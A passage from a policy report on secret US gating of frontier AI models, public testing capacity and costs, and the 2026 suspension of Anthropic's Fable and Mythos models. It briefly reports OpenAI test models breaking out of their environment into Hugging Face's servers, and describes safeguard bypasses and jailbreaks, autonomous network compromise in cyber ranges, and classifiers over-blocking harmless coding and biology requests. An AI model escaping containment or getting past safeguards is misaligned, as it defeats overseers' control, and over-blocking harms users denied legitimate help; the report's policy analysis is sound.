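On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It also asked for the names of the participating companies and the legal basis of the scheme, but did not request the classified benchmarks. Only one agency addressed the substance of the request within three weeks, and it said limited resources would delay its answer. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

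Arthur Rothrock, who runs a company that makes AI software for lawyers, supported the suit with a sworn statement, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (Rothrock, 2026). His company had already filed its own suit against the United States in June. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

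Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the lawsuit led the White House science office to hand over 132 pages by 15 September. The office had redacted nearly everything of substance, and the pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer said she expected to agree soon on a timetable for further documents.

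Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the White House had still not released the framework as of 13 October. There is no sign that it has done so since.

| Requirement | Anthropic and OpenAI | US government since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, with some very broad grounds for refusal | No; the threshold is classified and the criteria for partners are secret |
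| Reasons for refusal | No guarantee of specific reasons | No known procedure |
| Equal treatment | Common application forms, but invited partners kept their place in Anthropic's top tier | Outsiders cannot check; some large developers have seen the rules |
| Appeal | Weak; Anthropic allows a new application, and OpenAI's support staff cannot override a refusal | No known procedure |
| Independent review | No outside body can reverse a refusal | Courts exist, but the order creates no right to sue and secrecy hides the decisions |
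| Removable officials | Only owners and directors can dismiss staff | Voters and Congress have some control, but no single official is responsible |

### Conner's criticism and the White House's reply

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, set out the main criticism in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Conner concludes that OpenAI had noticed what happened to its competitor. The journalist Timothy B. Lee had also used the term de facto licensing in June, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026).

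Conner suggests that the administration could abuse its choice of trusted partners before an election by giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model, refusing the Democratic one and keeping both decisions secret. He has no evidence that anything like this has happened, and his think tank is a liberal critic of the administration. But the concern applies to any president, because under secret rules no outsider could tell an honest selection from a corrupt one. Conner also accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

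Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds a commercial objection. The big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Open models are exempt, so this does their developers less harm for now. A start-up building its first closed frontier model has more to lose, since it may have to plan for a review that its competitors have already studied.

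The administration replies that the scheme is voluntary, and the order supports this by disclaiming any mandatory licensing. But WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that the disclaimer does not address export controls. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls the scheme a system of soft compliance, 高 reports. In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

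The reply also addresses only the developer's consent. OpenAI may have freely agreed to let officials vet its partners, but a hospital those officials reject has not agreed to this. A voluntary arrangement can leave the hospital worse off than an openly compulsory one, because federal courts generally review an agency's final decisions. Here the agency can say that it only gave advice and the company decided, while the company can say that it was following the government's wishes.

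Security justifies some of the secrecy, and the order itself called for a classified benchmarking process. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and hostile intelligence services could learn from published tests which capabilities worry American officials most.

The security argument for secrecy is weaker for the names of partners, because Anthropic and OpenAI have already named many of theirs, including Apple and Bank of America. A full list would still show attackers where to steal access, and some have tried to reach restricted models through trusted programmes. There is almost no security reason to hide the eligibility rules or the appeals process, since an attacker would learn little more from them than from the companies' own application pages.

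European law shows that a government can demand access to models under public rules. RUSI contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's AI Act, whose published articles set out when the European Commission's AI Office may request information and evaluate a model. Those powers cover testing models rather than vetting users, but the contrast still undermines any claim that the whole framework must be secret.

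### What a company can and cannot offer

Some companies have disclosed more about their failures than the government has about its rules. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page account of what went wrong, and two independent research groups it had invited published their own analysis. Protect Democracy's lawsuit cites this disclosure as an example for the government to follow.

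Companies can adopt other parts of the list too. Anthropic could publish its error rates and give every refused applicant specific reasons. It could also set up an outside appeals panel, as Meta did in 2020 when it created its Oversight Board and agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a commitment at the White House to independent audits and stronger internal controls. An auditor could check whether a developer applies its own criteria consistently.

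However, a company remains free to change its mind about a promise that is only morally binding. If Anthropic abolished its appeals panel next year, licence holders might have rights under their contracts, but a hospital waiting to appeal a refusal would probably have no legal claim because it has no licence contract. A household that loses electricity also has no contract with the company, and it has no vote on who runs it.

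Critics of the government can use tools that would not work against a company. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover OpenAI, so nobody could have used it to demand even 132 redacted pages about Daybreak. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for its criteria. Congress also had some leverage over Gold Eagle, because the clearinghouse relies on legal protections for sharing information that were due to expire on 30 September. A senior official had said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. But Congress can use that leverage well only if it knows what it is voting for, and Protect Democracy complained that Congress had not seen the programme's terms.

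These tools have achieved little so far, and a federal agency that took over licensing under the present rules would give the hospital no more explanation than a company does. Congress could change that by requiring Anthropic and OpenAI to publish their criteria, give reasons and accept court review, while letting the companies, rather than an agency, make the individual decisions. The hospital would then have a legal remedy against the company, and voters could hold Congress responsible for the rules.

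## How much technical capacity governments have and what more would cost

An agency needs people who understand AI models whether it grants access licences itself or only checks the companies' decisions. The United Kingdom has a sizeable team of such people, and developers credit it with finding weaknesses in their models. The United States has a smaller team with strong technical staff but little money and little influence over what the government does. The European Union has legal powers over developers that neither team has.

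### CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It changed its name in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but budget documents and bills in Congress from earlier in the year use the name CAISI.

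CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress appropriated $10 million of this, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. For 2027 the White House requested $27 million and 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, probably because it counts a routine adjustment to NIST's wider AI budget as CAISI's. The increase had apparently not arrived by November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year.

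Transformer reported in July that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News puts CAISI's allocation, excluding the loan, at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI spends $80 million to $90 million a year. In October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), or about $161 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Even if spread over four years, the new money would exceed CAISI's whole 2027 budget request each year.

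The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, by the Commission's count. Many of them fund research, promote AI in industry or apply parts of the AI Act that don't concern frontier models. That year the office also advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
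| Staff | 20 to 30 in March 2026 | More than three times CAISI's | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work |
| Money | About $15 million in 2026; $27 million requested for 2027 | Roughly $80–90 million a year; another £120 million announced in October | About €9 million in outside contracts advertised in 2025 |
| Access to closed models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | The Commission can demand it |
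| Power to restrict a model | None | None | The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw one |

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CAISI and UK AISI depend on developers' consent, which developers have mostly given so far because they like to say that a government has tested their models. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords in June that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release.

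### Pay and computing power

Most US federal employees could earn at most $195,200 in 2025, or $250,600 with bonuses. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper from an advocacy group aligned with President Trump, reports that the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which could cost an early employee of a frontier developer far more than the lower salary.

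In 2025 UK AISI advertised research posts at up to £145,000, or about $195,000 at October's exchange rate, which is almost exactly the American limit. That pay is more competitive in London, where salaries are lower than in San Francisco. Still, UK AISI's larger staff suggests that CAISI's difficulties come at least partly from its budget and unsettled position, not only from its pay limit.

NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated at the end of September, lists six teams, including one for cyber and one for chemistry and biology, and none of them was hiring. Applicants must be US citizens. Mahmood notes that most staff at American AI developers are foreign nationals, so the rule excludes a large share of the people with the right experience.

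UK AISI can use Britain's public AI supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 advanced chips. The United States has far more computing power, but almost all of it is in commercial data centres without the security accreditation that classified work requires. Mahmood cites the US military command for the Middle East, which obtained 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work in 2025. Its chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on a classified network. This shortage is a problem for the US government because it has classified the tests that decide which models are covered.

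A public tester can test a closed model without thousands of chips, because the model usually runs on the developer's servers. It needs the chips to run open models, train models for experiments or repeat a test without the developer watching.

### What public testers have found

Developers describe a model's tests and risks in a system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Transformer reports that neither card lists any found by CAISI. Developers choose what goes into a card, and CAISI may have reported problems that nobody published, so the comparison probably understates its work. But UK AISI's findings show that a public body can tell a developer something useful about its own model.

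UK AISI has also measured how dangerous models are without their safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI staff had hardened, with no planted way to break in. Both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

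Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than UK AISI had intended, so the result doesn't show that either model could break into a well-run bank. But someone making a threshold decision would want to know the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors, and UK AISI concluded that this difference supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the cyber capabilities of both models. A government with such results doesn't have to rely on the company's account of how capable a model is.

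CAISI's best-known published work concerns Chinese models. In a letter, Republican senator Ted Budd praised its reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Anyone can download the weights of these models, so CAISI could test them without permission, and nobody can restrict them to vetted users. CAISI also tests closed American models, the kind that access licences cover, but outsiders have seen much less of that work.

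### Testing without influence over decisions

CAISI lacked influence more than skill in 2026. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on language models at OpenAI. But officials and companies don't have to listen to them. CAISI tested an Anthropic model shortly before the export controls in June, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision to impose them.

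The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its head. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. If the White House removed Burns because of his former employer, it will find few candidates who are both qualified and acceptable, because most people with hands-on experience of frontier models have worked for a frontier developer.

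In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Budd wrote to the White House, pointing out that Executive Order 14409 had put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the classified tests and the threshold for covered models, and asked it to let CAISI continue its work alongside them. The administration's 2027 budget request includes $5 million for CAISI to research and publish evaluations of frontier models.

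The halt was only partial. NIST has published guidance under the centre's new name, including a draft on measuring how much AI improves what people can do. It also lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the first press report of the ban, so the restriction may apply mainly to American models. Assessments of those models would matter most to a hospital or court that wanted to know whether a capability deserved its restrictions.

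In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report in The Information. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November ABC News reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that White House officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, because working closer to the White House would give the centre's officials more influence over decisions but also make them easier to pressure.

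UK AISI has no power to regulate either, but ministers listen to it. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham read a parliamentary committee two passages from a letter the institute had sent him the day before (transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). One warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He then set out four principles for AI policy, which he said came partly from the institute. One was independent verification of developers' safety claims. In explaining the principles, Burnham also said that developers should concentrate powerful models in the hands of good actors and keep them from bad ones, which is the aim of gated access.

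The British government also published the experts' advice, so people outside government can compare it with what ministers do. The institute's website lists it as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

UK AISI's accountability is imperfect. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to the institute's director that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date finally offered fell when members were away. The institute may also move closer to the prime minister. Computer Weekly reports that a government spokeswoman in the Lords said it would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, though the institute still describes itself as part of the science department.

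In the decision model, the state gained from its own tests because it acted on the results. A state that ignores its test results decides no better than one without testers, but still has to pay for them. Giving CAISI more money would therefore achieve little unless the law also required the decision-maker to consider CAISI's findings and explain any departure from them.

### How much expertise a licensing authority needs

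An official may not need to be as good as a developer's best engineer, although sceptics of state licensing often assume so. *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work well enough to follow and question the people who do it. A good film critic may be unable to direct a film, and many managers of engineering projects could not do their engineers' jobs.

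Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, but had never done the physics. In 2006 he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine other physicists tried to tell who had written which answers. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

If the distinction applies to AI, a licensing authority needs many people who can judge technical work and only a few who can do it. How many depends on the decision:

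- Threshold decisions need some people with contributory expertise. A developer's report may leave out the test that would have worried an official, and someone who only reads reports might not notice. UK AISI's staff can notice, because they build such tests themselves.
- Admission decisions need very little knowledge of AI. To decide on the hospital's application for Defense Access, an official has to confirm that the hospital exists, that it controls its accounts and that its plans make sense. An experienced security auditor could do this after some training on what the tier allows.
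- Supervision needs contributory expertise at the developer, where someone has to interpret an alert within minutes. An official who reviews the suspension afterwards needs enough interactional expertise to ask why the investigator found the account suspicious and to recognise a poor answer.

Collins's experiment has two limits here. First, the physicists had no reason to mislead him, whereas a biased developer may present its evidence selectively. Second, an official who can follow the conversation could still miss what nobody mentions. The authority therefore needs at least a small testing team of its own.

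Interactional expertise also takes a long time to acquire and comes from talking to practitioners. In AI, most practitioners work for the companies the authority would oversee. Officials who learn everything from Anthropic's and OpenAI's engineers may come to share the engineers' view of which risks are serious, even if nobody tries to influence them. A public testing team helps with this too, because officials can learn from colleagues instead. Models change so quickly that officials would have to keep up these conversations or lose the skill.

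### The $26 million and $84 million estimates

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published the most detailed estimate of what CAISI needs. It listed the tasks that the Commerce Secretary and the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan had given the centre, then priced the staff, computing and contracts for each.

IFP estimates that a "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It could test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and write basic standards, but it would have little capacity to work with companies or other governments. The 2027 budget request would roughly cover this version. An "equipped" CAISI, able to carry out all its tasks, would cost $84 million.

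| Part of the equipped estimate | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing frontier AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing | About $32 million |

IFP estimates that each employee costs about $350,000. This is the top ordinary federal salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices and administration, a ratio taken from NIST's accounts. IFP adds 10% to the total staff cost for other overheads, then adds 10% of that subtotal for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing. On these assumptions, $84 million would pay for roughly 185 people and about $5.7 million of computing. The limited version would employ about 57 people by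 the same method.

IFP uses one salary for everyone, which is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. Paying 50 senior staff $500,000 instead of $195,200 would add about $15 million a year, before any extra overheads. To cover that, an equipped CAISI would have to give up about 40 other posts or have a budget of around $100 million.

IFP's assumption about tests is more doubtful. It expects that CAISI can use a test for many years before a major update, freeing the engineers who built it for other work. UK AISI's experience in cyber suggests otherwise. A model first beat its small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and by December two models had beaten its hardest network. CAISI might need to keep most of its test builders permanently, at least in the fields where access licences matter most.

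Computing may be a smaller problem than it looks. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 a run in UK AISI's test, so a thousand runs would cost $168,000, about half the cost of one employee. Building a realistic network and reviewing what the model did take far more of the budget. The 8% for computing would be too little if CAISI also wanted to train models or run large open ones for research.

IFP considers its estimate of $84 million to be on a par with spending by peer organisations, which fits the $80 million to $90 million that UK AISI appears to spend. It also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does. That figure looks too high, because US federal spending is about four times British government spending, so a British budget of $80 million to $90 million scales up to between $320 million and $360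 million.

But neither figure is a good measure of need, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. Comparing absolute amounts is more useful and supports an estimate of around $84 million.

Others give similar estimates. Mahmood recommends $50 million to $100 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His bill provides $20 million. Transformer explains that this is the most a House rule lets such bills authorise, under a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

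### What licensing would add

None of these sums includes granting licences. IFP priced a body that tests models and advises, with nobody to read applications or review suspensions.

The export bureau's licensing division, which has 218 posts, gives a rough idea of the additional cost. At $350,000 each, that many posts would cost about $76 million. Most case officers are not AI specialists, so the cost may be closer to half that, about $38 million.

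Supervision requires people on duty at night and at weekends. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. Four desks would need 20 employees, who would cost about $7 million.

Including an equipped CAISI, the total is roughly $130 million a year, or nearly $170 million if case officers cost as much as researchers. These figures are guesses and could change a great deal with the volume of applications. An authority that only tested models and heard appeals, leaving admission decisions to developers, could manage with much less.

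### Routes to more capacity

**Higher pay** is the simplest route and creates the least dependence on developers, because the public pays. The federal personnel office can already let agencies exceed the normal pay limit for critical positions. The Pentagon can hire a limited number of highly qualified experts outside the usual rules, and Mahmood proposes letting other agency heads hire up to 20 AI experts in the same way. Even a $500,000 salary would not match developers' best offers, so some staff would still treat the job as a step towards working for a developer and might avoid offending a future employer. Banning staff from joining a regulated company for a year or two after they leave would reduce that temptation but also put off some recruits.

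Higher pay won't attract researchers who expect to lose the job. After CAISI lost two directors in four months, they may reasonably prefer a lower salary at a university. Defining the centre's duties in law would cost almost nothing and might attract more of them.

**Short tours and secondments** bring in people who would not make a career of the civil service. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress he wants an organisation that can recruit talented people for "tours of duty". The US Tech Force, a federal scheme that places technical staff in agencies for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Under another programme, universities and non-profit organisations lend staff to an agency and can share the cost.

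Such recruits bring up-to-date tacit knowledge, but they take what they learn with them when they leave. If everyone stayed for two years, an authority of 185 people would have to replace about 92 of them each year. Some of those leaving would join developers, and they would know in detail how the government tests models and which weaknesses its testers look for.

The conflict of interest is most serious in Mahmood's proposal for a part-time reserve, whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. An OpenAI engineer could help assess an Anthropic model while still employed by OpenAI. Reservists from developers might safely teach officials or build general tools. The authority should use people from universities and non-profits for work on particular models or applicants, though they too may depend on developers for grants.

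Fees would protect the authority from Congress's annual budget negotiations, but some applicants might be unable to pay them. If applicants had to cover $38 million a year for admission decisions, and 200 applied every working day, each would pay about $760. A hospital could afford that, but an independent security researcher might not. If the authority earned its income from approvals, it would also have a reason to approve more applicants.

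A compulsory levy on frontier developers would avoid both problems. Anthropic's annualised revenue in July was about $65 billion, judging by the valuation it reportedly hoped for. If Anthropic alone paid the whole $130 million, that would be about 0.2% of its revenue. Congress should set the amount by law, because an authority that had to negotiate it with the companies each year would be vulnerable to pressure from them.

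**Donations** carry more risk than a levy, since donors can stop giving. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. IFP recommends using the foundation for fellowships and joint projects, and sensibly says CAISI would still need public money for its core work. A developer that paid for fellowships on one risk could draw attention away from another without interfering with any tests.

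**Money from elsewhere in government** would keep CAISI from depending on the industry. IFP suggests that NIST transfer funds from its main research account, or that other agencies pay CAISI for tests. But the administration has asked Congress to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and if Congress agrees, any transfer would come out of a smaller budget. Agencies that pay for tests would also choose which tests CAISI runs. They could still share specialists with CAISI, which wouldn't need to hire its own expert on biological weapons if it could use one at the Department of Energy.

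**Computing from developers** is the quickest way to add capacity and the hardest to make independent. Britain is setting up a public AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, so it has no licensing decisions for the companies to influence. The credits will let it do much more than its budget would allow, but much of its work will run on the two companies' models, and it would need a great deal of new money if either company stopped providing credits.

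A licensing authority could not safely accept the same terms. If its officials used donated access to Claude to sort applications for Anthropic's programmes, Anthropic could slow down its own overseer by changing the terms of the gift. The authority would depend on Anthropic far less if it bought the service under contract at the normal price and had a second supplier ready to take over.

A larger budget cannot secure access for testing, because a closed model runs only where its developer allows it to. The EU makes such access a legal duty, but developers give it to CAISI and UK AISI voluntarily and could withdraw it after an unwelcome result.

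## What happened when the US government suspended two Anthropic models

CAISI cannot make a developer hand over a model for testing, but in June 2026 the US government took two models off the market within about a day of hearing about a flaw in one of them. The Commerce Department did this with export controls, in the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was and had no agreed way to measure it.

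### What each side knew before the release

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on cyber safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

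Anthropic had told officials the release date several times and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). US officials, UK AISI and private testers had also spent thousands of hours helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's own documentation for Fable describes a jailbreak that UK AISI developed within hours.

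Officials were more worried about who was using Mythos. A few weeks earlier, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) summarises Washington Post reporting that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, and the company named in press reports denies any link with China. The episode damaged trust, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable was released.

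### From Amazon's finding to the shutdown

That week, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials, who encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the problem came up during a call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Jassy told Bessent that other developers' models worried him too.

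On Friday morning senior officials met to discuss the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in three calls with officials that the bypass was specific and much less serious than a general jailbreak. They wanted him to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. David Sacks, an investor who advises the administration, says that Amodei refused and that officials issued the order reluctantly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (2026).

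Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it had switched both models off for everyone by 10 p.m., so even an American hospital with only American staff would have lost access to Fable 5.

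Export law governs transfers to foreigners, so it gave the government a rule based on nationality, which had little to do with the problem. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and the other over exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second power had never before been applied to every foreigner in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security had also advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

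### Two accounts of the same flaw

Anthropic said from the start that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. On 12 June it said officials had given it only "verbal evidence", though it had seen a report it believed was behind the order. It described the results as a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own older Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

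This is a strong argument if the tests were sound, because an attacker who can get the same code from an older model loses nothing when Fable goes offline. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. Its own list of what Fable's classifiers should block, published in early July, includes exploit development, so the safeguards appear to have let through something they were meant to stop, even if it did little harm.

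The administration said the jailbreak had come from a "highly credible trusted partner", but it published no technical evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said this was CAISI's job. He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

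Transformer, by contrast, reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved, although its staff seem to have tested the model days before the shutdown. It attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. The two accounts are compatible if CAISI had assessed the model's capabilities, which nobody disputed, but not how serious Amazon's bypass was.

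The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported a different reason for the order, which was that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. That would explain why the order covered Mythos. Vetted partners were already using Mythos with reduced safeguards, so a way past Fable's filters would have made little difference to them. If the suspicion was correct, the government had the kind of intelligence about a user that a developer usually lacks. But the usual response to one suspect user would be to withdraw that user's access, and the order went much further.

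### How the models came back

By Sunday 14 June senior Anthropic staff were in Washington, and the next day they met officials, including Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, for technical talks. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. By Thursday the two sides were negotiating common benchmarks for judging future jailbreaks, according to Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026).

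The government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but he didn't say what had changed. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government had in effect granted more than 100 access licences in one document, without publishing any criteria.

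Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. That made some sense, because the government knew who the listed organisations were but nothing about most Fable users. But the list left out foreign defenders. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, and the EU lost it within days.

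Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with an additional safeguard classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, and that the rest may produce answers too vague to help an attacker. This figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop other techniques.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say how many more, so outsiders cannot weigh the increase against the 99%. Fable passes blocked requests to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained about restricted coding tasks and blocked answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The biology complaints may have had another cause, since Anthropic built the new classifier for computer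 security. In October, Anthropic was still working to reduce false alarms for people writing secure code.

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the Commerce Department had considered too weak for the models to stay on the market. Outsiders can't compare Anthropic's summary with what CAISI wrote, because CAISI's publications have reportedly been halted.

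### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a similar process before its model was on sale. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, not a flaw found in its safeguards. The request was therefore closer to a threshold decision than the order against Anthropic was.

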